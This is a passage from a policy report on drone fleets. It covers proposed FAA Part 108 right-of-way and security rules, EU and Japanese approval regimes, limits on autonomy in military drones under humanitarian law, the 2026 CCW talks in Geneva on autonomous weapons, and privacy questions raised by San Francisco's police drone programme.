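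Staffing is another constraint. DroneXL lists proposed limits of 14 hours on duty a day and 50 a week, with a day off each week. A week has 168 hours, so the city would need at least four people to keep one supervisor on duty around the clock, and seven to keep two, before counting holidays and illness.

### Who gives way

Right of way drew the most comments of any issue the FAA has singled out in its Part 108 proposal. A small drone must currently give way to every other aircraft. Part 108 would instead require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some encounters.

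The broadcast is ADS-B, which airliners and many smaller aircraft use to transmit their GPS position, height and speed about once a second. Gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters can legally fly without it in much of the airspace near the ground. Under the proposal, a drone would have right of way over crewed aircraft except in four cases, listed in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). The drone would still have to yield if the crewed aircraft was broadcasting by ADS-B or an approved alternative, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or flying over the most densely populated areas.

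The change is justified on the grounds that a drone can easily detect an aircraft that broadcasts but may not detect one that doesn't. One operator told the GAO that its drones could detect broadcasting aircraft a few miles away. If a helicopter flying at 60 metres per second and a drone flying at 10 metres per second were three miles (4.8 kilometres) apart and heading towards each other, the drone would have about 69 seconds to move out of the way.

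The pilot of a helicopter that is not broadcasting its position would have little time to avoid a drone. If the pilot first saw the drone at 300 metres, a distance chosen for illustration, the two aircraft would meet in just over four seconds. A legal duty to give way does not help someone who cannot see what to avoid. Remote ID does not solve this problem, because its designers did not intend it for crewed aircraft. One study described by the GAO also found that the range of drones' broadcasts varied greatly.

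Low-flying pilots made similar objections. The National Agricultural Aviation Association warned in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association reports in *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule* that firefighting, agricultural and balloon pilots joined it in seeking simpler right-of-way rules. These groups have an interest in keeping their existing priority, but they also know better than most how hard it is to see a small object while flying near the ground.

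Their opponents reply that crewed aircraft should broadcast their position. Many commenters supported wider use of ADS-B or an alternative, and some said that requiring aircraft to broadcast at low altitude was the only viable way to reduce the risk of collisions. The business aviation association NBAA (2025) argued that if all aircraft broadcast their position and drones could detect and avoid them, the existing right-of-way rules would need only minor revision. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B for crewed flights below 500 feet (about 150 metres) but decided against proposing it because of the cost. A smaller group opposed requiring more equipment on crewed aircraft and suggested that the drone side should bear more of the cost of sharing the airspace.

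Cheap portable transmitters could settle much of this argument. Gliders and balloons often have no electrical system to power ordinary equipment, and the FAA wants a portable device that their pilots could carry to keep their right of way. Government tests in 2024 found that a transmitter's position in the cockpit, the direction it faced and the aircraft's structure could all weaken its signal. In January 2026, the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days and asked whether suitable devices were available and, if not, how soon they could be. Taking right of way from pilots without broadcasting equipment would be hard to defend before they can buy a suitable device.

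The FAA can let police and security aircraft turn off their broadcasts during sensitive missions. It raised this problem with the GAO when discussing an advisory committee's earlier recommendation that aircraft without broadcasting equipment should yield to drones. Outside the four exceptions, the FAA's own proposal has the same weakness. For the city, the obvious danger is that a police helicopter that is not broadcasting arrives at an incident one of the city's drones is already filming. The helicopter and drone crews need a direct way to talk to each other, regardless of which aircraft has priority under the rule.

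When GPS is jammed, a helicopter can't broadcast a reliable position and a drone may be unable to determine its own. A second means of detection, such as a camera, microphones or radar on the ground, would help. Pilots' groups already want drones to use one to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. FAA officials told the GAO that such sensors would still be available during GPS jamming or spoofing.

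Drone companies answer that extra equipment makes a drone heavier, which makes a collision more dangerous. Cameras can also mistake birds for aircraft, and microphones pick up wind and traffic. Ground radar avoids the extra weight, but it can have a short range and is hard to move. These drawbacks matter less to a city with fixed docks than to a company that works somewhere new each week, so the city could put radar near its busiest docks and the hospital heliport.

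The FAA wants all aircraft eventually to share their positions electronically, using new technology that lets drones and other aircraft communicate in both directions. The FAA's planning documents give about 2035 as the expected date for the first capabilities. The GAO's main criticism is that the FAA has not set out specific actions, with clear roles and technical milestones, for including drones. The Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, agreed with the GAO's recommendation to develop them. The GAO interviewed about two dozen organisations and warns that their opinions do not represent the whole industry, but its finding about the missing plan comes from the FAA's own documents.

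According to DroneXL, drones within 50 feet (15 metres) of power lines, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines would not need to detect other aircraft, provided the owner of the infrastructure agreed to the flight. This exception makes sense because crewed aircraft rarely fly that close to a power line, but it depends on the drone knowing where it is. The cheap inertial sensor in the earlier example was 18 metres off after one minute without satellite navigation. That error could put a drone outside the exempt area while its flight computer still showed it beside the line. The city's inspection drones should therefore confirm their distance from the line with a camera or distance sensor.

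### What security an operator would owe

The proposed Part 108 would make cybersecurity a condition of flying beyond visual line of sight. Operators would have to protect their networks, devices and data from unauthorised access, prepare for and respond to attacks, collect data on whether their protections work, and control access to their buildings. *Hacker No Fly Zone*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that cybersecurity duties would also apply to manufacturers and to automated data service providers, the companies that would help keep drones apart. Manufacturers would have to protect their aircraft from intentional electronic interference.

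The FAA's summary describes these duties as policies and processes and does not prescribe particular protections, such as signed commands. This lets operators adopt better methods as they appear, but an operator could also have a strong written policy and still fly drones with message signing turned off. The city's reviewer should ask for test results that show each policy is being followed, such as a drone refusing an unsigned command.

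The duty to report may be more valuable. Operators would have to tell the FAA about lost control or communication, precautionary landings, failures of a data service, unauthorised access to their networks or data, and security breaches that made them lose control of a drone. At the hypothetical rate of one lost connection per 1,000 flights, the city would file about 55 such reports a year. Reports from many operators could reveal interference in one district, or a fault in one drone model, that no single operator would recognise. They would not reveal attacks that nobody noticed, and an operator that fears losing its permit has a reason not to search for them thoroughly.

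The TSA's part of the plan covers people and cargo. The agency would vet operations supervisors, flight coordinators and other staff, with checks that could include terrorist watchlists, immigration status and fingerprint-based criminal records. These checks might keep someone with a relevant conviction from getting a login, but they can't identify employees who will later take a bribe, so the city would still need to limit what each login allows.

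Package delivery companies would also need a limited security programme approved by the TSA. According to Nilsson, it would include a security coordinator and controls to keep explosives and incendiary devices out of the cargo. The TSA asked for comments on how such requirements should apply to delivery and other drone work. Under the proposal, the city's sensing fleet would not need a security programme, but it might if its emergency drones began delivering defibrillators.

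This is understandable for an agency that mainly tries to keep dangerous objects and people off aircraft, but it leaves a gap for sensing fleets. A drone that carries only a camera can't deliver a bomb, but its images could show a saboteur where the power grid is weakest. The city should write its own security programme even if the TSA does not ask for one. The programme should name the person in charge, list who can command the drones and read their data, and say who may ground the fleet after an attack.

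### How Europe and Japan decide

Under the European Union's Regulation 2019/947, the approval a drone flight needs depends on the type of operation. Simple flights within sight need no prior approval, while most flights beyond it fall into a "specific" category that requires a risk assessment. In the usual method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), the operator first scores the danger to people on the ground, using the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then scores the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. The operator can lower these scores, for instance by flying at quieter times or fitting a parachute. Together, the two scores give one of six levels. At higher levels, the operator must provide stronger evidence that the drone, the crew and the procedures are reliable.

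Since 5 December 2022, Japan has allowed drones to fly beyond visual line of sight over populated areas without observers along the route. These flights, which it calls Level 4, require the highest class of both aircraft certificate and drone pilot's licence, as well as the transport ministry's approval of the operation.

| Decision | US proposal | European Union, specific category | Japan, Level 4 |
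|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The organisation, through an operations supervisor | The operator, which names a remote pilot or, for autonomous flights, assigns the pilot's duties | The operator and a licensed pilot |
| Drones per person | No general number; the manufacturer's instructions and FAA approval set the limit | No general number; the operator has to justify its plan | The ministry considers it when approving the operation |
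| Avoiding crewed aircraft | Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast must yield in some airspace | The drone must avoid crewed aircraft | The drone must avoid crewed aircraft |
| Security | Cybersecurity policies, incident reports and staff vetting | Measures against unlawful interference and unauthorised access | Cybersecurity requirements in aircraft certification |

The systems differ mainly in what they rely on. The American proposal relies heavily on the organisation and the manufacturer's automation, the European system on an argument about one particular operation, and the Japanese system on a certified aircraft with a licensed pilot. A licence proves that the pilot has learned to fly and knows the rules, but it doesn't shorten the 38-minute queue, so a Japanese fleet with one pilot for 20 drones would need the same failsafes as an American one.

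Under the European method, SORA, an assessment that considers one drone losing satellite navigation may conclude that the supervisor can handle it. The method would reveal the problem if the authority also asked about all 20 drones losing navigation at once, so the city would have to add that case. SORA also deals mainly with accidents and covers deliberate attacks only where they affect the aircraft's airworthiness, so an operator can complete it carefully and still overlook a stolen login. National authorities grant the approvals, so strictness and speed can vary between countries.

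Europe also treats crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their positions differently. Countries can designate areas as "U-space", where digital services coordinate drone traffic. Crewed aircraft in these areas must make their positions electronically visible unless they are under air traffic control. Like the US proposal, this places a burden on their pilots, but they must broadcast their positions rather than spot a small drone and turn away. The requirement applies only in U-space, which limits both the burden and the benefit.

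EU aviation safety rules generally exclude police and firefighting flights, which fall under national law unless a country chooses to apply the EU rules. A city could therefore use the same drone to inspect a power line under an EU approval in the morning and to follow a suspect under national police rules in the afternoon. The reviewer should apply the stricter supervision and security requirements to both flights, because the drone, its software and the person watching it are the same.

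## Deciding how much autonomy to allow a military fleet

An army sets its own limits on its drone fleet, within the law of armed conflict and its government's policy, and doesn't need an aviation regulator's approval to fly 20 drones over a front. It has to settle most of these limits before a mission, because jamming may prevent anyone from stepping in once the drones are in the air.

### Flying, searching, identifying and attacking

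An army can automate four functions separately.

| Function | What the software does | What an error can cause | In the military fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying | Follows a route, avoids obstacles, comes home | The drone crashes, strays or falls into enemy hands | Automated |
| Searching | Chooses where to look next | The fleet leaves part of its area unwatched | Automated, within an area that a commander chose |
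| Identifying | Decides what an object in the picture is | The map shows a weapon where there is none, or omits civilians | Software proposes, an analyst confirms |
| Attacking | Decides to use force against the object | People die | The fleet carries no weapons |

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons by their use of force. Its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes them as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". By this definition, a drone that flies itself 50 kilometres to photograph a bridge is not an autonomous weapon, though a much cruder drone that picks what to hit would be one.

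Two systems can together select and attack targets without human involvement, even if neither does so alone. This would happen if an unarmed drone fleet sent its findings directly to a gun that fired at every target the fleet reported. The reviewer therefore has to trace the data beyond the fleet until it reaches a person who can stop an attack.

### How an unarmed fleet shapes an attack

Once a confirmed mark is on the shared map, an officer who has not seen the video may choose it as a target, and a gun crew who have not seen the map may fire at its coordinates.

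Any of the errors described earlier can enter this chain, whether a decoy, a wrong position, a misreading by the software or an out-of-date picture. A wrong position leads forces to fire at whatever is at those coordinates. Information about uncertainty can also be lost between the software and the map. The software may rate an object as 60% likely to be a launcher and the analyst may call it "probable", but the map marks it with the same symbol as a confirmed launcher.

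Requiring human confirmation is a much weaker safeguard when the software marks more objects than an analyst can check properly. Suppose it marks 600 objects a day in the fleet's 60 hours of video, and 10% of the marks are wrong. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each needs five hours. If the analyst catches nine errors in ten, six false marks a day still reach the map. If the army then makes the software more sensitive and it produces 6,000 marks a day with the same error rate, checking them properly would take 50 hours. If the analyst skimmed them instead and caught only half the errors, 300 false marks a day would reach the map.

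The most important observation for civilians may be that the drones saw nobody, which is never marked with a symbol. Suppose a family is sheltering in a house, and one of them is outside 5% of the time. A single brief look would miss them 95% of the time. Ten looks, far enough apart to be independent, would still miss them 60% of the time. An officer who reads "no civilians seen" needs to know how long the drones watched and what they could not see.

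People can misread good video too. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after surveillance drones had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours. The people watching believed the driver was preparing an attack and mistook containers in the car for explosives. The US Air Force's inspector general later found no violation of the law, but blamed confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The video had shown a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, although the child was easy to miss.

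The command link worked that day and people made every decision, so human control does not prevent every mistake. Software might have noticed the child, but it might also have labelled the containers as explosives with high confidence, which would have reinforced the mistake.

### Whether autonomy defeats jamming

The main military argument for onboard autonomy is that an enemy cannot stop a drone by jamming a communications link it does not need. This is true almost by definition, but it is a much stronger argument for automating some functions than others.

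Autonomy works best for flying. A drone that can continue its route through a jammed area will often come out on the other side. It still has to navigate without satellites, since the enemy will probably jam their signals too.

The argument is weaker for reconnaissance, because a scout is useful only if its findings reach someone. If a drone takes 20 minutes to carry its images home, a vehicle it filmed driving at 10 metres per second could be 12 kilometres away by then. Onboard identification helps because a one-kilobyte text report, about 1.4 million times smaller than the video of a 24-minute flight, could get through during a short gap in the jamming. But the analyst would receive the drone's identification without the evidence for it. Sending a small still image with each report would be a sensible compromise, and the map should show which marks nobody has been able to check.

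If jamming cuts the link during the final approach of an attack, after a person has chosen the target, software can keep the drone on course. Jamming is therefore a good reason to automate the final approach. To let software choose the target as well, an army needs a further argument, such as that the link will fail before anyone can see the target, or that it has too few operators.

Public evidence from Ukraine mostly concerns flying and the final approach. Kateryna Bondar estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, but even a much smaller gain would explain the interest in autonomous navigation. On the Ukrainian cargo drones described earlier, by contrast, software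 flies most of the route and an operator takes over near the end.

It is less clear how often software has chosen whom or what to attack. *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Moscow Times, describes the AI-assisted weapons already used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as semi-autonomous. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays campaigners' claims that armies have already tested or used "killer robots" in Ukraine and Gaza. The two articles may be describing some of the same weapons, since people disagree about whether a drone that completes an attack on a target chosen by a person counts as autonomous. Neither article gives the number of attacks in which software chose the target.

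In Ukraine, both armies also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the operator. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, so the operator can keep watching and can break off the mission at any point. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, so it suits only some missions. An army that wants autonomy because of jamming should first show why a fibre or a better radio would not work.

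Autonomy also gives an enemy less reason to jam a drone's radio link and more reason to fool its camera with decoys. But if a drone gains authority when its link fails, anyone with a jammer can decide when that happens. Losing the link should therefore never expand what a drone is allowed to do. The Pentagon included a rule of this kind in its first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. If communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform was not to select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

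### A drone that nobody can recall

A supervisor would stop an attack over the same link that an enemy can jam. This may be necessary if soldiers surrender after the drone leaves, an ambulance arrives, or headquarters discovers that the target was marked wrongly. An army may also need to stop a drone that has lost its way, as the ones that reached the Baltic states had.

Defenders of autonomy reply that nobody can recall an artillery shell either. The comparison is fair for weapons that fly for a minute or so towards a place someone chose, but less convincing for a drone that may search for half an hour and then attack something no person has seen. Their argument would be stronger if the drone were more like the shell, with limits on the area it may search, how long it may search, and the types of target it may attack.

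A regulator can estimate how much the first two limits help. If civilian vehicles arrive at random, the chance that at least one enters the area after the last human check is:

P = 1 − e^(−λ*At*)

Here λ is the number of arrivals per square kilometre per hour, *A* is the area in square kilometres, and *t* is the time in hours since a person last checked. The table assumes one arrival per square kilometre every eight hours, so λ is 0.125.

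| Area | Time since the last human check | Chance that a civilian vehicle has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km² | 30 minutes | 22% |
| 4 km² | 3 minutes | 2.5% |
| 1 km² | 30 minutes | 6.1% |
| 1 km² | 3 minutes | 0.6% |

Tighter limits reduce the risk, but real traffic is not random. During an evacuation, many vehicles may arrive at once, which would make an estimate from the previous week useless.

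The limits also depend on equipment that an enemy can feed false signals. The drone applies the area limit using its own estimate of its position. The cheap inertial sensor in the earlier example would be 1.8 kilometres off after ten minutes, so a drone that relied on it could not determine whether it was inside a one-kilometre square. The time limit needs a separate timer that starts at launch, because spoofing can also falsify the drone's clock. If the drone can no longer confirm that it is within its limits, it should lose permission to attack.

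Limiting the types of target a fleet may attack keeps some of the hardest judgements away from its recognition software, but the limits still depend on that software, which a decoy or an unusual paint scheme may fool. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the United Nations and the ICRC want to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. A radar looks much the same and serves much the same purpose from one day to the next, whereas a person may be a soldier, a civilian or someone trying to surrender. But a tank crew may also be trying to surrender, so allowing attacks only on vehicles does not remove the problem.

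An unarmed scout that nobody can recall is less dangerous than an armed one, but the army may find its data just as hard to withdraw. If five units have copied a false mark and jamming has cut off one of them, that unit may still act on the mark after headquarters has deleted it. The expiry time recommended earlier for each mark would still work, because the unit's own map can apply it without a link to headquarters.

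### What humanitarian law requires

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, does not mention autonomous drones. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. Nobody may attack a person who is surrendering or is out of action because of wounds.

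An unarmed fleet matters legally because officers often rely on its pictures to meet the duty to verify. If an officer can see that a mark is two hours old and that no person has confirmed it, and a drone could look again in five minutes, the officer has probably not done everything feasible to verify it.

The protocol also requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If a drone is out of contact, headquarters may learn this but be unable to stop the attack. One reading is that the law requires only what is feasible at the time. Another is that an army can't escape the duty by choosing a weapon it cannot stop. The second reading goes too far if it would rule out every shell and missile, but it is persuasive when a fibre-optic cable or a shorter search would have kept a person able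 to intervene.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) notes that Article 36 of the protocol also legally obliges many states to review new weapons before using them. The article covers weapons, means and methods of warfare, so it is debatable whether it applies to an unarmed drone. If the fleet's software determines what appears on a target list, the army has good reason to review it, and should repeat the review after any update that changes what the software recognises.

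Governments disagree about whether these rules are enough. The United States, in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), argued that the new technologies can help armies comply with humanitarian law and that the talks should consider how to obtain those benefits. This is plausible, because a drone that risks no crew can wait and look again, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot. According to Jurist, most governments at the November 2026 talks said the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

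The existing rules apply to every attack, so an army gains no legal freedom by handing a decision to software. But they do not specify how often recognition software may be wrong or how long a drone may search alone, so two armies could apply the same duty to do "everything feasible" and set very different limits.

### Who answers for a mistaken attack

A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, whatever equipment they use. Individual guilt is harder to establish. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If an officer attacks a building because of a convincing but false mark on the map, perhaps no one is guilty. The Pentagon disciplined nobody after the Kabul strike, in which people had made all the decisions.

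Autonomy can widen this existing gap in accountability. With each step that moves to software, one fewer person has to explain a judgement. The supplier may blame the army's settings, and the army may blame the software. Someone still chooses the area and launches the swarm, even though responsibility looks harder to assign when no single drone is in charge.

The army can name the responsible people beforehand. One officer accepts the software after seeing its measured error rates. Another approves each search area and time limit, an analyst signs each confirmed mark, and a commander orders any attack. Each of them needs enough information and time to refuse. An analyst who has to clear 6,000 marks in a shift cannot meaningfully answer for every mark they sign, so the officer who set the workload should share the responsibility.

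### American and British policy

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The 2023 version required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

The directive required senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before use. It exempted some defensive systems that work under an operator's supervision, such as those that protect a base from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary could waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive also called for realistic testing and for weapons that complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that could not do so had to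 stop or ask an operator for further input. American policy therefore already included the limits on area and time discussed above, but it did not specify numbers for them.

The directive did not apply to unarmed platforms. A reconnaissance fleet could therefore supply the information for many attacks without going through the senior review that an autonomous weapon would need. A US buyer should ask for an equivalent review of the fleet's recognition software.

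The United States has kept to the same approach in diplomacy. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes talks in Geneva that ended on 6 March 2026, where several states wanted a binding requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. US representatives restated their long-standing position instead of accepting fixed thresholds that could constrain operations. Stanciuc reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. The Pentagon can amend a directive without a vote in Congress, so a buyer should check which version applies before signing a contract.

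The United Kingdom's policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase, this makes the amount of control depend on the circumstances. Suppose an officer sends a drone to search four square kilometres for half an hour and attack any launcher it finds. The officer could claim to have exercised judgement by choosing the area and the type of target. A critic could answer that nobody judged the particular launcher or noticed who was standing beside it. Both phrases allow either reading, so the army has to settle the question in its own rules.

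### What states agreed in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons through separate agreements called protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The convention's expert group spent three years working on elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting.

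The states that want a treaty considered this work ready for negotiation. In September 2025, Brazil called the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations" on behalf of 42 countries. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports more than 70 supporters a year later. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the quickest timetable, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee, instead proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

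On the day the conference opened, Russian Foreign Ministry official Konstantin Vorontsov said that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that Russia did not think the time had come for further restrictions or prohibitions, according to the Russian state outlet RT (2026). He supported more talks, however, and hoped for a new mandate for the expert group that took every member's position into account. Kommersant (2026) reported that a month earlier the ministry had refused to support the efforts of "radically minded states".

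The United States has given a more practical reason for not starting treaty negotiations. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time to begin negotiating". According to the outlet, the United States feared that a treaty would hamper useful, even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it. Washington preferred non-binding principles for all military uses of AI. The worry about enforcement is reasonable, since inspectors can't easily see from the outside whether a drone's software chooses its own targets, but voluntary principles are no easier to verify.

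The ICRC wanted binding rules at once, and told the expert group in a working paper that states "can – and must – now launch negotiations". In August, the ICRC and the UN secretary-general said in a joint appeal that "the risks have intensified" since their first appeal in 2023, as quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed. A clear majority had backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain. Supporters then accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text still included an instruction for states to "negotiate" and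 the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

States agreed to develop an instrument by consensus. The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Accounts differ on who prevented further progress. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States but says the final objections came from Russia. Stanciuc, citing Politico and NPR, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. These accounts are compatible, because Russia seems to have done most of the open blocking, which left several other states that did not want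 binding rules with less need to object themselves.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss view has some merit, because the group now has an instrument to draft and a date. But any state that dislikes the draft in 2028 can block it, as Russia could have this time.

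States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate them outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind them, but it could still influence what manufacturers build and which weapons allies will accept on their territory. An army that buys a fleet before 2028 should define human control in the contract rather than wait for states to agree on a definition in Geneva. The contract should give the search area, time limit, permitted target types and behaviour after a lost link as figures that a tester can check.

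## Deciding what a fleet may record, keep and share

A camera used to find a cracked insulator also films the gardens and windows behind it, so even a secure fleet can harm people through its recordings. The city must decide when its cameras run, what its software looks for, how long to keep recordings, where to store them, who may search them and who gets copies. Police programmes offer the best evidence on how such decisions turn out. San Francisco's is unusually well documented because some of its video leaked.

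### Police drone programmes in 2025 and 2026

About 1,500 US police and sheriff's departments were flying drones by late 2024, according to Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* (2025). Los Angeles police deployed drones more than 3,500 times in 2025, or nearly ten times a day (KFI AM 640, *LAPD Expands Drone Use With Over 3,500 Deployments In 2025*, 2026). San Francisco's fleet has grown from six drones to 98 since 2024.

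Published counts of San Francisco's police drone flights conflict. The police disclosed about 1,122 deployments for 2025, and *SFPD drone livestreams exposed operations online for months, investigation shows* (Bopp, 2026) reports more than 600 a month by February 2026. Yet WIRED counts only a little over 1,400 launches from May 2024 to March 2026, fewer than the 2025 total and that one month combined. Some counts may include training flights, which reached 274 in January according to ABC7 News' *A look at SFPD's new drone program*. The department's flight records may not resolve the discrepancy, since *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns* (Bultman, 2026) found vague and missing data in them.

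Police argue that a drone shows officers what they are about to face and can follow a car without a dangerous chase. San Francisco police also credit drones with a large part in the fall in crime, which KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (2026) puts at 25% last year and a further 20% so far this year. But the city also expanded its use of licence plate readers and surveillance cameras, so these figures don't show how much the drones contributed. The department says it is working with outside academics to evaluate the programme.

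A leak of police drone video in San Francisco gave civil-liberties groups their own evidence. In July 2026, WIRED reported that the city's police had left live video from five drones open to anyone with the web address, apparently for six months. Two security researchers recorded the feeds for about 48 hours, covering 20 flights. They obtained more than three hours of colour video, about as much thermal video, the drones' positions, and the names and e-mail addresses of six pilots. The police disabled the link and said they had no information that anyone else had watched. *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (48 Hills, 2026) reports that a captain later admitted to the city's police commission that the department does not know whether anyone else did.

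Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), watched the police drone videos and noticed that nobody in them looked up. The videos showed furniture and people inside apartments. Many flights seemed to achieve nothing, although a drone that finds nothing may save officers a trip. Because neither the police nor their critics chose these flights, they are better evidence of ordinary use than a demonstration for journalists. Still, twenty flights are a small sample, and a few were for training.

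### When the cameras run

The city can record from take-off to landing or only at the destination. A complete recording helps investigators after a crash and stops an operator from leaving out an embarrassing part. But most of what a drone films on its way across town has nothing to do with the call. Some police departments don't record on the way, while others keep the camera pointing forwards. Stanley argues that pointing the camera forwards offers no real protection, because the drones in the leaked videos still filmed so many windows and rooftops in passing.

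A drone can use its camera without recording. The city's emergency drones could navigate by camera, discard each image seconds later and store nothing until they arrive. On inspections, they could store only the photographs of pylons.

The city also has to decide what justifies a launch. Chula Vista, California, which pioneered the use of police drones as first responders in 2018, prohibits using them for general surveillance or patrols. Los Angeles police say their drones respond to calls and officers' requests and do not patrol. In *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026), the San Francisco Public Defender's Office and allied groups argue that patrols reverse the usual order of an investigation, because police watch people first and look for a reason afterwards.

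San Francisco's police proposed a much broader rule in their draft order, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), which would have allowed drones in almost any situation where the department could send an officer. On 14 October, the police commission voted 5–1 for an amended version (Solinsky Duryea, *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest*, 2026). It bars "general surveillance" but permits flights for "public safety", a phrase broad enough to allow much of the same surveillance. The city's Board of Supervisors must still approve the policy, because a 2021 state law requires such approval for police drones. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) reports heated hearings across California.

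One sign of misuse is a drone that arrives before there is a reason to send it. In Los Angeles, drones watched a protest for three and a half hours before police ordered the crowd to disperse, according to IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests*, which draws on reporting by The Intercept. A police official said a reported crime prompts 99% of drone flights to protests, but acknowledged that the department sometimes just wants to see how big a crowd is.

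The city's reviewer can look for this by comparing launch times with emergency call times. A flight's stated purpose is weaker evidence because operators can choose a convenient label. San Francisco's log listed one flight as both a criminal investigation and a well-being check.

### Searches from the air

In the United States, police generally need a warrant to search a place where people reasonably expect privacy. The Supreme Court ruled in *California v. Ciraolo* (1986) that looking into a fenced backyard from an aeroplane at 1,000 feet was not a search, and in *Florida v. Riley* (1989) it ruled the same for a helicopter at 400 feet. San Francisco police rely on this reasoning in *DGO 10.12 DPA Rec Grid and SFPD Responses*, calling drones extensions of their own eyes. The Public Defender's Office replies that neither case dealt with repeated drone flights that use enhanced cameras without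 a specific incident to investigate. Both points are fair, because the rulings allow a brief look but don't settle whether police need a warrant for routine drone surveillance.

The rule for thermal cameras is stricter. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to use a thermal imager to measure the heat coming from a house. State law can also be stricter. In *People v. Cook* (1985), California's Supreme Court held that police violated the state constitution by examining an enclosed backyard from an aircraft without a warrant.

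More recent cases concern what police do with the recordings. Baltimore police photographed about 90% of their city from the air for up to 12 hours a day. In 2021, a federal appeals court held that using these images was a search, because police could reconstruct people's movements from them. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to phone location data and rejected the argument that data covering a short period needs no protection. The San Francisco Public Defender's Office argues that drone video in a large police database poses a similar constitutional risk. Although this argument is by analogy, a city should take it seriously, because several lawful flights could together create an archive that police need a warrant to search.

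San Francisco's amended policy would require a warrant when officers use a drone explicitly to look into a home or an enclosed private yard. It would not stop a drone from filming inside the same home on its way somewhere else, as the leaked videos show.

### What the software may look for

The city needs software to sort its video, but it can limit what that software detects. Finding damaged insulators requires no information about people. Searching for a missing child requires detecting people but not recognising them. Software that reads licence plates or recognises faces identifies individuals, including many who have nothing to do with the call.

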